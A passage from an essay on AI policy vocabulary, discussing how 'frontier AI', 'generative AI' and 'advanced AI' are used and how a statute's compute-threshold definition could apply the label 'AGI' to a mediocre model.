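The substitutes for "AGI" have problems too. Maas notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, an online guide for people who work on extreme risks from AI, gives two meanings of "frontier AI": the most advanced models at a given time, or highly capable models that could threaten public safety. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stop being frontier AI in the first sense once better models overtook it, but it might remain frontier AI in the second sense for decades.

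People also object to the associations of "frontier". The guide mentions that one person connected the word with American expansion and colonialism, and that using it can make a writer seem sympathetic to the AI industry, which has adopted it. The guide's author prefers "advanced AI" as a neutral default but concedes that writers would usually have to explain what they mean by "advanced".

These objections matter less in a statute with a full definition. California's law would bind the same developers if it called frontier models "Category A". A legislature could attach the label "AGI" to California's definition without changing anyone's duties. But a model that crossed the compute threshold would then legally count as AGI even if its abilities were mediocre, and its developer would probably advertise it as AGI.
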